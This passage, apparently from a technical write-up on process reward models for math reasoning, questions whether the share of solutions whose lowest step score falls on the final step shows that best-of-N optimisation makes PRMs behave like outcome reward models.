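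Zhang and colleagues argue that optimising PRMs for best-of-N makes them behave like ORMs. As evidence, they counted how often a solution's lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer. This happened in 42.2% of responses for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, 44.5% for Math-Shepherd's, and 52.9% and 54.6% for the two versions of EurusPRM, compared with 17.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

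The concern is reasonable, but the share of solutions whose lowest score falls on the last step is a poor measure of it. In the worked example, the scores of 0.97, 0.10 and 0.06 are also lowest at the last step, although the PRM detected the error at step 2. A PRM that estimates value should often score the last step of a wrong solution lowest, because the chance of recovery is gone once the answer is written. A low share doesn't show that a PRM detects errors well, either. The Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels has one of the lowest shares (9.8%) and detects almost no errors on Omni-MATH, while the one trained on PRM800K has a higher share (26.8%) and detects far more.
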